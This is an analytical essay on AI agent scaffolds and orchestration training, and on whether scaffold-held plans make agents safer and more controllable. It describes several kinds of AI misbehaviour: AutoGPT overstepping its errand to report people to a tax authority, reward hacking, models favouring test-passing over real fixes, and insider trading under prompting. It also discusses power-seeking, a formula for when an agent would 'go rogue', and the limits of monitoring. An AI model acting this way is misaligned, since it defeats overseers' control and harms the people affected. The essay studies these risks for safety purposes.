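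The scaffold helped most when the answer depended on comparing many entries. On questions about pairs of entries in a long list, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100, even though the list fit within its context limit. It scored 43.9 when it could store the list in a variable but not call another model, 58.0 with one level of calls, and 76.0 with three levels. OpenCode with GPT-5 scored 4.8, even with the list in a file. Recursion mattered less for finding facts in a collection of 1,000 documents, where OpenCode scored 94.0 and the recursive system scored about 92.

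A model can also split a task badly. On a benchmark of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone and 50.6% in the recursive scaffold, but its mathematics score dropped from 26.0% to 5.6%. When Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to divide the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%. So people still had to supply part of the planning. With weaker models, a programming mistake in one call can also spoil all the calls below it. Qwen3-Coder's score on questions about code fell from 66 with no recursive calls to 44 with three levels of them.

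Training seems to quickly improve how well a model uses a scaffold. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 1,000 recursive runs by a much larger Qwen model. Its scores in the scaffold rose by a median of 28% on tasks from other domains, and it worked more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on texts of about 64,000 tokens, and the improvement carried over to texts of a million tokens.

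*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a related design, in which the model opens a separate context for a subproblem, solves it there and returns only the answer. At each step the model reads only the text of the subproblem it is working on. The model decides when to open a new context, but a fixed rule determines what it can see.

### How Kimi K2.5 learned to delegate

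Moonshot went further with reinforcement learning, training its model to act as an orchestrator that can create other agents, give them tasks and use their results (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2.5*, 2026). In Kimi's announcement, the company says the maximum is 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls, with no predefined roles or workflow.

Only the orchestrator learned during this training. The sub-agents were frozen earlier versions of the model, and the training treated their answers as observations, like search results. If both had learned at once, it would have been hard to tell whether a failure came from a poor division of the task or from a sub-agent's mistake.

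When Moonshot rewarded only the final result, the orchestrator could settle into doing everything itself, which the Kimi Team call "serial collapse". They therefore used a reward with three parts:

reward = λ₁ × sub-agents created + λ₂ × subtasks finished + quality of the result

The first part rewards the orchestrator for delegating. On its own, this would encourage it to create many useless agents, so the second part rewards subtasks that agents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result.

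Moonshot also based the orchestrator's limit on the number of steps in the slowest path instead of the total number of steps. Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to create three sub-agents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps. Because they run at the same time, this counts as 1 + 30 = 31 steps. Splitting the longest job into two jobs of 15 steps reduces the count to 16, while splitting the 10-step job saves nothing. The limit therefore favored dividing the work so that it finishes soonest.

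In Moonshot's own tests on broad web searches, delegation raised the score from 72.8 to 79.0 and made the work up to 4.5 times as fast. The orchestrator learned whether to split a task, where to split it and what to hand over. But it had help from Moonshot, which rewarded it for delegating at first and chose training tasks that were hard to finish one step at a time.

It is hard to know how common such training is. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists Kimi K2.5 as the only industrial system in its sample whose developer openly reports training the orchestrator this way. Moonshot's next version, K2.6, can use up to 300 sub-agents. Claude Code can also start sub-agents, but the survey does not count this as evidence that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to teach Claude when to start them.

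### What remains code

Training changes which actions a model chooses. It can't carry them out.

| Function | What a model can learn | What code still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a task | Where to divide it and what to delegate | Start the other agents and return their answers |
| Checking | When to test and what to look for | Run the tests |
| Replanning | When to give up on an approach | Report results and restore earlier files |
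| Tool access | Which tool to use, and how | Connect the tool and read the model's requests |
| Permissions | When to ask for approval | Hold the passwords and block forbidden actions |
| Storage | What to write down | Keep the notes between requests |
| Budget | How to work economically | Count the cost and stop the run |

A model can learn to perform most of the first three functions, though it can only partly take over checking, because a test or a second source adds information the model didn't have. Training also can't supply facts that may change afterward, such as tomorrow's opening hours.

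For the other four, a model can learn good habits but still depends on what the code allows. The DCAS experiments include failures that better planning could not have fixed. SERA and Nex-N1 had been trained with a limit of 32,768 tokens, slightly above the 32,000 that Claude Code allows for a reply. Their requests failed until Thangarajah and colleagues adjusted the models. When they tried to connect their own model to Codex, the program froze after 10 to 18 exchanges and produced no fixes.

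Kimi K2.5 also depends on outside settings. In one of its web-search tests, code limited the orchestrator to 15 steps and each sub-agent to 100. Moonshot tested the model's command-line skills without extended reasoning because its method of managing the conversation in reasoning mode was incompatible with the benchmark's scaffold. In the search tests, the prompt included instructions to reason carefully and verify uncertain information, so Moonshot didn't rely on training alone for checking.

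### Will better models need scaffolds?

One forecast is that elaborate scaffolds will become unnecessary as models improve. Thangarajah and colleagues point out that mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines long, solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified with a strong model. This agrees with the finding that switching scaffolds now has little effect on a strong model's success at coding. A future model might also write whatever tools it needs during a task, as the recursive models already write their own loops.

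Gundlach and colleagues consider that possibility but expect scaffolds to remain as important as they are now or become more so. They think companies will use more computing power to improve scaffolds, perhaps with AI doing some of the design work, and will combine many models for longer tasks. They present this as their personal view and acknowledge that their data can't show whether scaffolds have improved over time or how much more they could improve.

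Both forecasts could come true, because they can refer to different code. The first is more convincing for code that makes the plan, at least where developers can reward success automatically. Prompts that ask for self-criticism and routines that split every task in the same way add little once a model has learned to criticize its work and split tasks when doing so helps. But Gundlach and colleagues also count tools, memory and the rules for what a model can see as scaffolding. Longer tasks will need more of these, however well the model plans.

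New scaffolds may also keep appearing before models are trained to use them. The recursive scaffold greatly improved GPT-5's results before anyone had trained a model to use it, and training on 1,000 examples then made a small model much better at using it. Moonshot had to build the code for running a swarm of agents before its model could learn to direct one. A simple test of the first forecast would be to repeat the comparison with each new generation of models, using the best scaffold available at the time and leaving the models' reasoning on.

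Training could even make the choice of scaffold matter more. If Anthropic trains Claude mainly inside Claude Code, each new version may work better there and worse in other companies' scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues warn that those companies might then get worse results from a new Claude model, even if it is a better planner.

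## Is an agent safer when a scaffold does the planning?

An agent is somewhat safer when a scaffold holds its goal and plan, because people can read and change both. In 2023 several writers on AI safety hoped that this would make agents like AutoGPT much easier to control than other advanced AI systems. That depends on the agent following its written goal and plan, which is harder to assume now that developers train models on whole tasks. The hope is still partly justified, because current models can't work out a long plan without writing much of it down.

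### The case for readable agents

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the fullest version of the argument in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023). They use "language agent" to mean a program that calls a language model repeatedly and stores the agent's beliefs, goals and plans as sentences. Their examples include AutoGPT and BabyAGI, but they focus on Smallville, a simulated town whose residents ran on GPT-3.5.

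Each resident of Smallville starts with a short text about their job, relationships and goals. The code keeps a list of everything the resident observes, has the model score each entry's importance, and puts the relevant entries into later prompts. The model uses these entries to plan the resident's next day, and it can revise the plan if something unexpected happens. One resident, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

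Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue roughly as follows.

1. The agent's goal is a sentence in a file, so anyone with access can read it and rewrite it.
2. The agent's plan is in the file too, in ordinary language.
3. The code gives these sentences their effect. It puts the goal and beliefs into the prompt that asks for a plan, and the plan determines what the agent does next.
4. The agent's behaviour therefore follows from the text in the file, and people can stop an agent whose goal or plan looks dangerous.

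Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note in the journal version that the argument only requires the agent to behave as though it had beliefs and desires, not to really have them. They also accept that much of the network inside the agent is unreadable, but point out that the same is true of brains. People can still predict what a colleague will do from the colleague's reasons.

Stating an agent's goal in words also avoids some well-known failures of reinforcement learning. One team wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent would get the instruction in English, and GPT-4 can tell that flipping a brick isn't stacking it. In another experiment, an agent learned to open chests where there were many chests and few keys. In a world with plenty of keys, it collected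 keys as if they were the goal. An agent whose written goal is to open the chests has no reason to collect more keys than it needs.

### How much safer?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quantify their claim, starting from four probabilities that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed in 2021. All four are conditional on someone building an AI system with general, human-like abilities. The table shows Carlsmith's figures and two ways of revising them for language agents.

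| Claim | Carlsmith | Large revision | Modest revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| If so, some systems will meet situations in which they seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| If so, humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| If so, the result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four together | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

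Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini put the overall reduction in risk at about one order of magnitude, but their two examples reduce it about 200-fold and about fivefold. The examples differ because they first judged that language agents would lower some of the probabilities "very substantially", then tried two numerical readings of that phrase. The figures show how far the risk would fall if their argument were right, but they aren't evidence for the argument.

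### Agency from code or from training

Within two weeks of AutoGPT's release, Seth Herd reached a similar but more anxious view in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023). He predicted that loops like AutoGPT's would make language models much more capable, and called this terrible news. But he also thought that parts of the safety problem might turn out easier than most people expected, because these agents receive their goals and reason about them in English.

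Herd listed several problems that this leaves unsolved. A goal can be readable and still be bad, such as "reducing suffering", which someone had proposed and he emphatically rejected. An agent can also misinterpret its goal or lose track of it while pursuing subgoals, and further training can give the model aims that nobody wrote.

A related argument from 2023 concerns why the system pursues a goal. The model may be imitating a goal-seeking character from its training text. Developers may have fine-tuned it (trained it further) in a way that rewards effective pursuit of goals. Or programmers may have built goal pursuit into the scaffold, with a prompt that states the goal and code that carries out the resulting plan. According to this argument, the scaffold is by far the best source, because people can read the agent's working and edit its goal. Fine-tuning for results is the worst, because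 developers see whether the agent succeeded but not what it learned to aim for.

Developers can therefore train a model to answer single questions honestly and usefully, but they should leave the pursuit of long-range goals to the code. With the swimming pool errand, they could reward the model for reporting a web page accurately, but not for completing the whole errand. The advice also applies to selecting scaffolds automatically. If a program tries thousands of scaffolds on one task and keeps the most successful, that scaffold may pursue the task in ways that none of its prompts express.

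If training has already given the model an aim, the scaffold's files are less trustworthy, because the model writes much of what is in them.

### Does the written goal drive the choice?

The third step of the argument is the weakest. AutoGPT is a poor example of it because its code never acted on the plan. BabyAGI is a better one, since its code ran the tasks on the list. A readable plan can also make little difference to the result, as it did for one of the coding models that Thangarajah and colleagues trained.

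The file also never contains all of an agent's beliefs. GPT-4 would have learned in training that swimming pools often have shorter hours on Sundays, even if this wasn't written in the file. One reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's post asked how much of a person's real beliefs and desires text could capture. The same doubt applies to what a network has learned in training.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a future model, "GPT-10", that has developed goals of its own and uses the agent to promote them. In a reply to another reader, Kirk-Giannini wrote that such a model would have to work out that its answers were steering an agent, form a plan to exploit this, and preserve the plan between calls without anyone noticing. He thought this very unlikely, because the model forgets everything between calls and sees only isolated questions.

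The first of these obstacles hardly existed even in 2023. AutoGPT's prompt made it clear to GPT-4 that its replies were directing an agent, and the long instructions in today's coding scaffolds do the same. Forgetting is a more substantial obstacle, because a plan with many steps has to pass from one call to the next as text.

A preference doesn't need to be passed on in this way, because every call runs the same network and a tendency from training can appear in each call without a note in memory. Suppose training has made a coding model favour changes that pass the tests over changes that repair the fault. The stored goal may be "fix the bug", and each step of the plan may look reasonable, but the preference will still influence choices throughout the task. The reader who raised the objection made a similar point about training, which adjusts the network according to its behaviour over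 fairly long tasks. Training on whole tasks has since become much more common, which makes it harder to treat the written goal as the agent's only goal.

There is also evidence that written instructions can strongly influence a model's behaviour. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* cites a test in which a model could make an insider trade. The rate of misconduct was nearly 100% when the system prompt strongly encouraged it and nearly 0% when the prompt strongly discouraged it. This supports the third step when the instructions directly address the choice. But somebody has to foresee a choice to write instructions about it, and the model has to rely on its training for choices the instructions don't cover.

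Training can also help an agent follow its written goal. Herd wrote in a later comment that the biggest advantage of these agents was that developers train language models to follow instructions as intended. If so, the agent follows the sentence in the file mainly because of how the model was trained, and the scaffold helps by repeatedly including that sentence in the model's input.

A capable agent may also think about the wording of its goal. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* argues that any system with general abilities would reason a good deal about its top-level goals, though expert colleagues who saw a draft found this unintuitive in several ways. The agent might settle on an interpretation that the goal's author would not accept. Its written reasoning could then show more about what it is pursuing than the goal file does.

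### Behaviour that nobody wrote

An agent can also surprise its user even when the goal is clear and the model has no aims of its own. The tax lawyer Dan Neidle said in 2023 that he had asked AutoGPT to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes. It found some, then tried to report them to the British tax authority. That was a sensible step for someone interested in tax avoidance, but Neidle hadn't asked for it, and a human assistant would probably have checked first.

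This has more chances to happen as an agent makes more calls. Suppose BabyAGI starts with the two swimming pools and adds a task to check whether the posted hours are reliable. The next call adds a search for complaints about the pools, and the one after adds a report on the pools' managers. An observer can read every entry in the list, and each follows plausibly from the one before, but no entry describes the investigation as a whole. Herd's warning that agents can lose their goals among subgoals applies here.

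Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest having GPT-4 grade each plan for danger before the agent acts. They also suggest running, say, ten copies of the model and acting only if all recommend the same plan. If each copy independently recommended a harmful plan 10% of the time, all ten would do so only once in ten billion cases. But copies of one model share its training and blind spots, and if a prompt misleads them all in the same way, ten copies are no safer than one. The grader may also approve every step of the investigation into the pool managers unless it sees the original errand.

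A scaffold with clearly labelled parts is easy to supervise, but also easy to alter. If the goal is stored in a file, a supervisor can correct it by editing the file, but so can the agent if the code gives it permission. Programmers can prevent that with ordinary access controls, which work however the model plans.

### Anyone can write the goal

Someone can give an agent harmful goals even when those goals are readable, as happened with ChaosGPT. Scaffolds are also easy to build, as BabyAGI showed, so nobody can assume that every agent will store its plans where a supervisor can read them. Developers tend to copy and adapt the scaffolds that get results, which favours effective agents whether or not they are transparent.

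Herd expected that anyone would be able to start an agent and have it manage their social media or try to destroy humanity. He concluded that the world would eventually need very strong monitoring, including breaking all encryption. This conclusion is extreme, and he wrote the post quickly and described it as uncertain, but it shows how little he relied on readable agents alone for safety.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had set misuse aside and considered only the risk of people losing control of an AI system. In 2024 the philosopher Inchul Yum argued that this left out the main danger. If language agents are easier to control, they are also easier for malicious people to control, so the design could make the world less safe overall. Yum weighed the benefits of well-controlled AI, such as better cancer detection, against harms such as cyberattacks and wider surveillance, and judged the harms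 to be greater.

In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini replied that Yum should have compared the chance of each outcome with and without the design. Better cancer detection and surveillance depend on advances in computer vision and language models that will probably come anyway. Kirk-Giannini also objected that Yum had left loss of control off the list of harms, although preventing it was the whole case for language agents. Yum's examples of AI systems going wrong were mild, such as a virtual assistant that gives unhelpful answers about where to find cheese.

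Kirk-Giannini is right that the risks of misuse and loss of control should be compared, but he does not compare them. He agrees that misuse is serious and that reducing one risk may increase the other. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely could accept his method and still agree with Yum.

### Would developers keep the planning in the code?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected language agents to prevail over other designs. They thought such agents would be more capable and easier to use, and that companies and governments would prefer systems they could understand. But they acknowledged that agents trained by reinforcement learning might do better at tasks that take practice or experiment, and that investment would then go to those agents.

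A reader of their post predicted that developers would train language models themselves to act as agents, because such models would work better or earn more. Kirk-Giannini answered that this would be a different kind of system, and that the existence of less safe designs doesn't refute a claim about a safer one. This is correct, but as the reader pointed out, the estimate of how much language agents reduce overall risk also depends on how many people use them.

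The reader's prediction has held up well. Today's agents do take goals in ordinary language and run in a loop, but developers have trained many of the models inside them on complete tasks. One reason, Herd says in his later comment, is that written reasoning worked less well without special training than he had expected. People don't write down enough of their step-by-step thinking for a model to learn it from ordinary text, so improving it took special training, as in OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. The training that made agents useful was therefore close to what the advice about fine-tuning had warned against.

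Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had suggested that it would be safer to keep a model like GPT-4 and give it a longer memory, better tools and more speed. But GPT-4 planned badly, and AutoGPT's memory and tools did not make up for it. Following their suggestion in 2023 would have meant accepting a much weaker agent.

A more general worry comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods using more computing power tend to overtake systems that people design by hand. Developers could respond by using the extra computing power to search only among readable scaffolds, or by accepting slower progress in exchange for plans they can inspect. Both are technically possible. But elaborate scaffolds now add little to a strong model's success at coding, so a company that insisted on planning in the scaffold's code would mainly gain readability.

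### What an observer can read

The three places where a plan can be made differ in what a reader may miss and in how people can change the plan.

| Where the plan is | What an observer can read | What may be missing | How to change the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code around the model | The goal, the task list and the rule for choosing the next task | Why the model proposed those tasks, and what they add up to | Edit the list or the rule |
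| Written reasoning | The steps the model wrote, often including options it rejected | Influences the model did not mention | Change the prompt or stop the run |
| Activations | Fragments, such as a planned rhyme | Most of the computation | Alter the activations, so far only in small experiments |

If a supervisor deletes "find the north pool's hours" from a task list that the code enforces, the agent won't carry out that task unless a later call puts it back. Deleting the same line from a model's written reasoning may have no effect, because the model can work out again that it needs the hours. The supervisor therefore loses some control when the plan moves from the code into the transcript, even if the plan remains just as readable.

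The best remaining support for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view is that models can plan only a few steps ahead without writing. A project that takes days should therefore produce a lot of text, whether in a scaffold's files or in the model's reasoning. That text should include the steps of the plan, but an aim may be simple enough to guide each step without ever being written down.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. When a task is too hard for a model to do in its activations alone, the model has to use its written reasoning as working memory, so a reader sees part of the computation that produced the answer. When the model could have managed without writing, the text may only comment on a decision it had already made. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, but this is a habit that further training can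 change. Written reasoning should therefore reveal more about a week-long project than about a single bad command.

This distinction helps explain an older finding that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a hint in the prompt, such as the user's own guess at the answer, could sway GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model, which then gave reasons that never mentioned the hint. A model can adopt a suggested answer without any reasoning, so these models did not need the written steps to reach their answers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not very worried, because they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4 and thought that agents would not receive biased prompts. The second reason is weak, because an agent that reads web pages is constantly exposed to other people's opinions.

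The amount of text is also a problem. GPT-5's successful attempts at a sliding-tile puzzle took about 75,000 tokens each, or roughly 56,000 words. A person would need nearly four hours to read that much. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected less capable AI systems to do this reading, and some automation is clearly necessary. But an automated reader can work only with what the text contains, and Korbak and colleagues warn that changes in training or architecture could make written reasoning less informative. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

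## Does planning without a scaffold make goal-directed risk more plausible?

Planning without a scaffold makes goal-directed risk somewhat more plausible, because a model that can organise a long task in a bare loop could use the same ability to pursue an aim nobody intended. The risk also requires the model to have such an aim, and there is less evidence on that. When agents went far beyond their instructions in 2026, they mostly seem to have been trying to get a good result on their assigned task.

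### From a bare loop to a risk

The argument has four steps.

1. The model completes long tasks in a bare loop.
2. The loop's code doesn't plan, so the model supplies the planning.
3. A model that can plan for one aim can plan for others, including aims that its developers and users didn't intend.
4. The model therefore meets one of the conditions for goal-directed risk.

The opening claim is well supported for software, where Claude Opus 5.5 solved most of Liu and Han's hardest coding tasks with little more than a command line. But most of the evidence comes from tasks that a program can grade, and nobody has comparable figures for running a political campaign or a business.

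### Does the model supply the planning?

Even if the scaffold's code doesn't plan, the plan could still come from somewhere other than the model. A bug report may name the faulty file and describe the repair. Error messages can also guide an agent from one step to the next without the agent thinking further ahead. Training may also have given the agent useful habits, such as running the tests after every edit.

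One way to test for planning is to change the consequences of the agent's actions and see whether it chooses different steps. Suppose the swimming pool agent learns that it can afford only one more web search. An agent that plans might look for a council page that lists both pools, while one that follows a habit would search for the first pool as usual and have no money left to search for the second.

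The formal planning problems are better evidence on this point than the coding tasks, because the model has to write the whole plan before any step is carried out, so no error message can guide it. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved about two thirds of the new problems. At least some models can therefore plan on their own, mostly by working the plan out in writing.

Producing a plan isn't quite enough for goal-directed risk, though. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a model that continues the words "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan". It generates a plan, but not to choose actions that promote an objective. In a later essay, Carlsmith similarly distinguishes being able to plan from behaving a certain way because of a plan. An agent in a bare loop comes closer to behaving because of a plan, since it usually acts on what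 it has just written.

### Would the planning serve other aims?

A model might plan well only on the kinds of task it trained on, but the evidence is mixed. Replacing the names in formal planning problems with meaningless ones barely hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance, but GPT-5 did badly on sliding-tile puzzles although it did well on those formal problems. When Thangarajah and colleagues trained a coding model in Claude Code, only part of the improvement carried over to other scaffolds.

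A model wouldn't necessarily need unusual skills to pursue a harmful aim. A plan to obtain money or avoid a shutdown might involve writing software, searching the web, persuading people and directing other agents. Developers train models to do most of this for commercial reasons.

A coding agent can try a repair, run the tests, and try again if they fail. An agent doing something its supervisors would forbid has no such tests, and it may get only one attempt because a failure could alert them. Success in a bare loop often depends on retries, so it overstates how well the same model would carry out a plan that has to work the first time.

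### Planning among the other conditions

Carlsmith limits his argument about catastrophic risk to systems with three properties.

- Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy.
- Agentic planning means that it makes and executes plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world.
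- Strategic awareness means that the model of the world is good enough to represent what gaining or keeping power would achieve. A system with this property could answer "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a person, and would use the answer in its plans.

A system can have one of these without the others. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans extremely well but models only the game. Success in a bare loop is evidence of agentic planning, but weaker evidence of strategic awareness, since a model can fix a bug without considering who could switch it off. Today's language models can discuss such things, but we don't yet know how often they use that knowledge when they choose what to do.

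An account of goal-directed agency from 2020 divides the matter more finely, into six traits that each come in degrees.

| Trait | Meaning | What long tasks in a bare loop show |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | The system understands that its behaviour affects the world | Some, since the agent has to expect its commands to change things |
| Planning | It considers many possible courses of action, including long ones | A good deal, if habits and error messages can't explain the success |
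| Consequentialism | It chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | Some, though the valued outcome is usually the assigned one |
| Scale | It cares about effects that are distant or far in the future | Very little, since the tasks end within hours or days |
| Coherence | It works as a unit towards the plan it judges best | Some, at least for the length of the task |
| Flexibility | It adapts its plan when circumstances change | A good deal |

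The agent's time horizon matters most here, because power is worth acquiring only if there is time to use it. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that has ten minutes to finish a coding task. Stealing extra computing power might help, but the agent would run out of time before it could benefit.

The 2020 account also argued that agency doesn't come automatically with intelligence. A system develops these traits only if its training selects for them, and a model trained to answer questions might become very knowledgeable without them. Since then, developers have trained models on whole tasks, which is the kind of selection the account described. Success without a scaffold may matter most as a sign of this training, which made the planning code unnecessary and also had more opportunity to shape what the model aims for.

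### Being able to pursue a goal and having one

A chess program can plan a checkmate without having any goal after the game ends. Carlsmith likewise allows that a system may plan when given a task and have no continuing objective otherwise. A language model in a loop could work the same way. Its planning would then serve whatever goal the user typed in, as GPT-3.5's did in the ChaosGPT stunt, and the danger would be misuse.

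An agent's performance won't reveal whether it has further aims. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that success becomes a weaker sign of good aims as models improve, since a capable system with other objectives may behave helpfully to serve them.

An agent with an unintended aim might still have no reason to act on it. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to steal about $10 million from her company, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how content she is with her job.

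One can put the comparison roughly in symbols. Let p be the chance of success, A the value of what success brings, I the dislike of what it takes to get there, F the cost of failure, and S the value of carrying on as normal. Going rogue is the better option if

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

Suppose A is 10, I is 2, F is 6 and S is 1. At a 30% chance of success, the left side is −1.8, so the agent does its job. At 60%, it is 2.4, so the agent goes rogue. The agent switches at 50%, without any change in its motives.

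Better planning can therefore raise the risk without giving a model any new aim. But if the agent has no use for power, A is zero and the left side stays negative however well the agent plans. Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of the requirements concerning agency and the structure of their motives. He finds it much less clear that going rogue would be worthwhile for them overall, and notes that people can affect both their motives and their options.

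### Two systems with the same score

Two hypothetical agents each complete 70% of a set of errands about swimming pools. Every errand takes 50 steps, and one uncorrected error ruins it.

One agent is a weak model in an elaborate scaffold, and the other is a strong model in a bare loop. The weak model gets 95% of steps right. Its scaffold splits up the errand and checks each result against the council's register of pools. This check catches nine in ten errors, and the model gets one retry for each error caught. That raises its accuracy to about 99.3%, which the strong model reaches with no check, so the two agents would score about the same on a benchmark.

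Now someone gives both agents a different aim, to get the north pool shut down. The register can't help judge a letter of complaint, so the weak model loses its check.

| Situation | Weak model, elaborate scaffold | Strong model, bare loop |
|---|---|---|
| Original errands | 70% | 70% |
| Original errands, check removed | 8% | 70% |
| New aim, same reliability per step | 8% | 70% |
| New aim, each step one percentage point less reliable | 5% | 42% |

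The strong model's planning transfers much better because it isn't tied to the register. But as the last row shows, even a slight loss of reliability greatly reduces its success rate over 50 steps. A high score on coding tasks therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on a long project of another kind.

The agents also differ in who can redirect them. Anyone who can edit the first agent's task list, including an intruder, can redirect it. A supervisor can rewrite the second agent's prompt, but if training has given the model a preference of its own, only its developer can remove that preference, by retraining the model.

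Without its checking code, the first agent is nearly useless for long tasks. The second has no planning code to remove, but it still depends on the loop, and its plans have no effect if someone stops the code that carries out its commands. Stopping that code works as a safeguard for both agents, but only people who control the computers can do it. Someone with a copy of the strong model could write another loop in an afternoon.

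### Was needing a scaffold ever a protection?

A critic could answer that the comparison overstates the importance of the scaffold. Scaffolds are easy to build, as BabyAGI showed, and if anyone can add one, a model that needs a scaffold is hardly safer than one that doesn't. For the same reason, evaluators already treat a model's score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Carlsmith's definitions support the critic. In his report, a planner can consist of many interacting parts that don't plan individually. In a later essay, he suggests that building agents out of separate parts might make them safer, but he says his arguments about dangerous agents still apply to the combination. If BabyAGI had planned well, it would have met the planning condition as fully as a single network that planned well.

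The critic is right that where planning happens doesn't determine whether a system is dangerous. But the need for a scaffold did limit what people could do with a weak model, especially for open-ended aims. The scaffolds that anyone could copy in 2023 did not turn GPT-4 into a competent planner. The ones that helped most relied on good tests, formal rules or a conventional planner, which someone had to supply for each kind of problem, and nobody had a verifier for a task like closing a swimming pool. The limit has weakened as models have improved.

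Simple scaffolds also help strong models. If the second agent in the example had a check as good as the first agent's, its success on the original errands would rise from 70% to 96%.

### Do models use the abilities they have?

A model may be able to plan and still not bother. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this tendency separately from ability. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it like this:

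goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

For example, a model might have to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model reaches 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 cm out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

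The tests used a version of Blocksworld with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. Averaging four measurements halves that error. The goal in other tasks was two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, the model also had to build the towers while the software replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

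Everitt and colleagues tested each ability alone to estimate what a model would achieve if it used its abilities fully. For instance, they measured how accurately a model estimated heights when that was its only job, then simulated 10,000 attempts by an agent that made errors of that size and otherwise chose the best blocks. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, 30 times for each task and number of blocks.

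Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements when they had to estimate heights as part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed.

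The models' ranking by how hard they pursued a goal stayed roughly the same across the tasks, and it differed from their ranking by ability. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower in isolation, but did no better than other models when building was part of a larger task. So a model's ability to plan is weak evidence of how hard it will pursue a goal.

These models are old, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because those often invented the environment's replies, so the results don't show whether today's agents still give up early. The study also measured only the pursuit of goals stated in the prompt. A model that stops measuring may be making too little effort, or it may be following something it learned in training, such as keeping its answers short. Low commitment to the user's goal can therefore indicate another aim, though the one in this example is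 harmless.

### Consistent errors and random ones

If an agent pursues an unintended aim, its failures should have something in common. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether they do. They divided a model's errors into bias, which is the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which isn't:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a pool opens at 9. One agent always reports that it opens at 10, so its average squared error is 1, and all of it is bias. Another reports 8 half the time and 10 the other half. Its average squared error is also 1, but its average answer is correct, so all the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

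They ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. Most questions got at least 30 attempts. For the software repairs, they recorded which tests each attempt passed.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. This could be because harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were less consistent but about as accurate.

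Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions, but at least as inconsistently on the hardest questions, though that second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, they got better both at aiming for the right point and at staying on course, but their aim improved faster.

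Hägele and colleagues conclude that capable AI systems will fail more like industrial accidents than like agents with a wrong goal. This matters for long plans because Carlsmith also requires an agent to be coherent enough to carry out the plan it chose earlier. An agent that changes direction every hour is unlikely to complete a secret project that takes a month.

Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, the total error halves, but incoherence rises from 50% to 75%. Varied outcomes can also come from pursuing a single goal, as when a burglar tries a different window each night.

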